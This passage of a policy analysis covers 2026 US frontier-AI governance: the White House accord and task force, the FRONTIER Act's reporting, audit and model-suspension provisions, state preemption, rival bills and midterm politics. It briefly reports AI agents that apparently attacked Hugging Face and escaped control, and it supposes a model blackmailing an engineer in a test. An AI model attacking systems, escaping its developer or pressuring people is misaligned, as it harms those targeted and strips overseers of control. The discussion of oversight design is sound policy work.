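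Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force also plans a committee, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC, to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The Justice Department publicly launched its own task force on 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That group focuses on deliberate misuse, so it doesn't cover an accidental loss of control.

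Members of the group do not all seem to want the same thing. Kupor said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait for the companies", and he is considering how to verify their safety claims independently. He also opposed slowing development, because other countries would continue. Sacks is an outside participant, and the group's report must consider the consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks of AI. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue and has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as a model. Both agencies can punish firms that break their rules, which makes them odd examples for a voluntary system.

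Two House Democrats were sceptical. Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's point is hard to rebut, because Trump or his successor could dissolve the task force as easily as Trump created it.

### How much has changed

There is good evidence that senior officials now take safety more seriously than they did in 2025. Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax", but in September he signed a document that commits companies to guard against unintended actions by their models. Officials are also considering a wider range of safety issues. The accord includes alignment, and the task force has asked for advice on controlling models, which Lutnick's 2025 instructions and the June order had left out.

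The administration's method has changed much less. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance had made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

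Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) goes further, describing the accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, when Trump ordered a process for government review of new models. That slightly overstates the change, because the accord did not cancel the review. But the accord lets companies choose their own examiners, whereas government testers examine the models under the June order.

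Critics could describe the accord as cooperation on the companies' terms, which is accurate for some companies. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step". The description fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they had asked for compulsory rules and got a voluntary agreement. They had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord changed little for them. It may have been a bigger change for Meta and xAI, which had been slower to accept government testing.

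The administration therefore kept its central 2025 policy of leaving developers free of binding federal safety duties, but it became more willing to discuss the dangers and press companies about them. That pressure may have some effect while officials stay interested, because companies remember what happened to Fable 5.

Eastland connects Trump's shift to the November elections and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The elections were probably part of the reason. Democrats won both houses of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But officials met the companies again and set the accord's first deadlines a month after the vote, so the administration's interest in the accord at least outlasted the campaign.

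## What would Congress put in place of the old oversight?

The most detailed proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, they published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill would again require developers to report risks to the federal government and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. In return, states would lose most of their power to regulate the same risks. The House had not passed the bill by early December.

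### From the draft to the bill

The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered fraud, job training and research. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

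The sponsors made substantial changes between the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table's details on the draft's audits, fines and expiry date come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act of July 2026 |
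|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| **Outside checks** | Licensed auditors every six months | A yearly audit, and for the largest developers a licensed assessor who reports at least every six months |
| **Who oversees developers** | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
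| **Maximum fine for breaking these duties** | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| **Emergency orders** | No section on them | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | None |
| **State laws displaced** | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
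| **When preemption ends** | After three years | Never |

The draft would have given CAISI a mandate from Congress, which it has never had. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times the centre's recent budget.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The new Under Secretary would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the bill does not call for Senate confirmation. CAISI's testers could still supply the technical evidence, but only if the department asked them to.

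### Who would have to do what

Under the FRONTIER Act, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must meet all these requirements and keep a licensed assessor.

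The spending test would narrow a gap in California's SB 53. A company that has spent $3 billion on AI and sold $60 million of products is exempt from most of the California law, but the federal bill would cover it. A laboratory that has sold nothing would still avoid the framework and the audit, however much it spent.

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

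Much as California does, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The sponsors added help with cyber weapons to the list of ways a model can cause such harm.

The duties go further than those in California's SB 53 in several ways. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas a weak framework can satisfy SB 53 if it covers every required topic. A developer that redacts a published report must send the government the full text, while SB 53 only requires the developer to keep it.

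The licensed assessor would judge whether a company follows its own framework, and also whether its safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The second question is harder than the one the Illinois auditors will face, and nobody has an agreed method for answering it. An assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk.

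The bill addresses the complaint that Trump's September accord leaves nobody to judge the auditors. Assessors would have to prove they are independent of the industry to get a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke that licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The federal bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life were at imminent risk. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face. The federal bill might have required a report, because it counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody is injured. The report would have been due by 23 July, three days after OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI might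 have argued that it still had control because it could switch the agents off.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The fine of up to $1 million survived from the draft, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days would owe up to

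30 × $1 million = $30 million.

A $30 million fine is about 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with a run rate of $47 billion. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. An order would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

### Could an official stop a model?

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

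1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
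3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Courts cannot review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

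Suppose again that a developer tells the Commerce Department that the model it will release next week gives novices real help in making a biological weapon. The Secretary could forbid the release under section 8, and the developer's report could serve as evidence.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists now qualifies even if nobody is yet planning an attack. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require more.

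The case is harder when a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic could have argued at a hearing that it had reported uncertainty rather than a material risk. The Secretary could still have tried a provisional order, which requires less proof, and looked for better evidence in the following weeks.

Many of the problems that developers admit to would fall below the threshold. If a top-tier developer reported that its model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of the company. The assessor could recommend changes, and the company would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do. The bill itself does not require the company to accept the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might. For these lesser risks, the bill mostly punishes failures to disclose,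 assess and report.

Officials also have to learn about a danger in time. A company in the top tier must give its assessor access to records and staff on request, and the assessor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller developers have no assessor. They could wait until the day of release to publish their test results, and the quarterly summaries that some of them must send the government cover only risks from their internal use of a model. Biden's reporting duty was a better way to get early warning from these companies.

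Section 8 goes further than the export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline. An order under it could block Americans as well as foreigners from using a model, and could stop the developer from using the model internally or training it further. Such an order would therefore suit a case where a model had escaped its developer's control inside a data centre, but it would do little about weights that a developer had already published.

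The sponsors also wanted to limit this power, so Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could not avoid the hearing by citing that risk in a private letter. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick based his letter to Anthropic on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A later Secretary could claim that this is a different risk from the one in Section 8, and a court would have to decide whether it is.

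Anthropic would have had more protection under section 8 than it had in June. Lutnick would have had to explain the basis of the order, state the conditions for lifting it and notify Congress within three days. But Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days, so the whole shutdown could have taken place under a provisional order that courts could not ordinarily review.

The bill does not require the Secretary to act. An assessor's referral only puts the matter before the Secretary "for consideration", so a Secretary who thought delaying a model was more dangerous than releasing it could leave it on the market.

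### What the states would give up

The sponsors offer developers a single national standard in exchange for these duties. States could no longer require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

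The bill would preempt state law on a narrower range of subjects than the draft, which would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI content. But the bill's preemption would be permanent, while the draft's would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Permanent preemption would give Congress less reason to revisit the subject if the federal rules proved too weak.

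If the ban on state rules displaced SB 53, there could be up to a year in which no law required a developer to publish a safety framework. The ban has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. California might argue that the ban covers only "new" obligations and so spares a law already in force, but the summary from Trahan's office suggests that the ban would cover existing laws too.

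States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal fines. They could still use general laws on nuisance or unfair competition, as California's attorney general did against OpenAI in November. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive too, because the federal bill does not list them among the subjects closed to the states.

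Most published objections concern the June draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, told MeriTalk that preventing states from acting was "not acceptable". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called it "a generational mistake". He argued that state lawmakers had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled.

On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. The sponsors have partly addressed that concern by listing the subjects the bill covers. A list is harder for a company to interpret broadly than the phrase "regulating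 the development" of AI models.

Safety advocates disagreed about whether the exchange was worthwhile. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In July, the sponsors added a power to suspend a model. This strengthens the federal side of the exchange, because none of the three state laws appears to contain such a power.

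Industry was also divided. Hendrix notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Others in the industry opposed it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Some House Republicans worried about innovation, and the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

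### Other proposals to halt a model

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. It contains similar duties on testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, and would also override some state laws. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the court reviews the decision later.

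A judge would better protect developers from a political or mistaken shutdown, which Anthropic has reason to fear after June. But a court hearing takes time, and a published model can spread within hours. The choice between the two bills depends partly on whether the government seems more likely to act too late or without good reason.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By that description, the Secretary could not order a shutdown in response to a developer's warning, because the harm must already have occurred.

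Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take the opposite approach in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to review it, without requiring a finding against any particular model. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would stop models with unresolved risks, along with many that nobody has found to be dangerous.

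### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

That result is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety laws than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centres. Crowell & Moring count more than 40, while Landes cites a tally of about 33 out of roughly 45. These campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. More direct evidence comes from an Annenberg survey earlier in the year, in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

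The election weakened the case for Trahan's original compromise, since her party will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Politico reported in November that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

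Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a proposal, whose summary Trahan released on 19 November, that would leave more protective state laws in place. This would meet the main objection from unions and state legislators but give developers less in return. Companies could still face different, stricter rules in each state, the situation that led several Republicans to support the bill.

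The parties still cooperate to some extent. In November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions, they also plan to consult their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies and advise Congress on what happened. A caucus cannot compel companies to answer, so it will depend on those contacts or on committees with subpoena power.

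### The defence bill and the President's veto

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Neither appears to have happened by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act had at least 11 co-sponsors at that point. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The annual defence bill is more likely to carry AI provisions this year, but they concern chips. Members of both parties want the fiscal 2027 bill to limit chip exports to China, and House leaders of both parties support adding some limits. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still circulating versions of the text. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. These limits would neither require American developers to report a dangerous model nor let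 officials stop one.

A Democratic Congress will still need Republican votes to pass an AI safety law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Trump might not veto every version. In September he signed an accord that left open the possibility of turning its promises into law, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the national standard he has repeatedly requested. But the White House's March framework opposed a new federal body to write AI rules, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

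His staff also objected to a Utah bill with similar duties. The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate.

Trahan's rewrite probably makes a veto more likely, because it removes the broad preemption that Trump wants and adds to the duties his staff have resisted.
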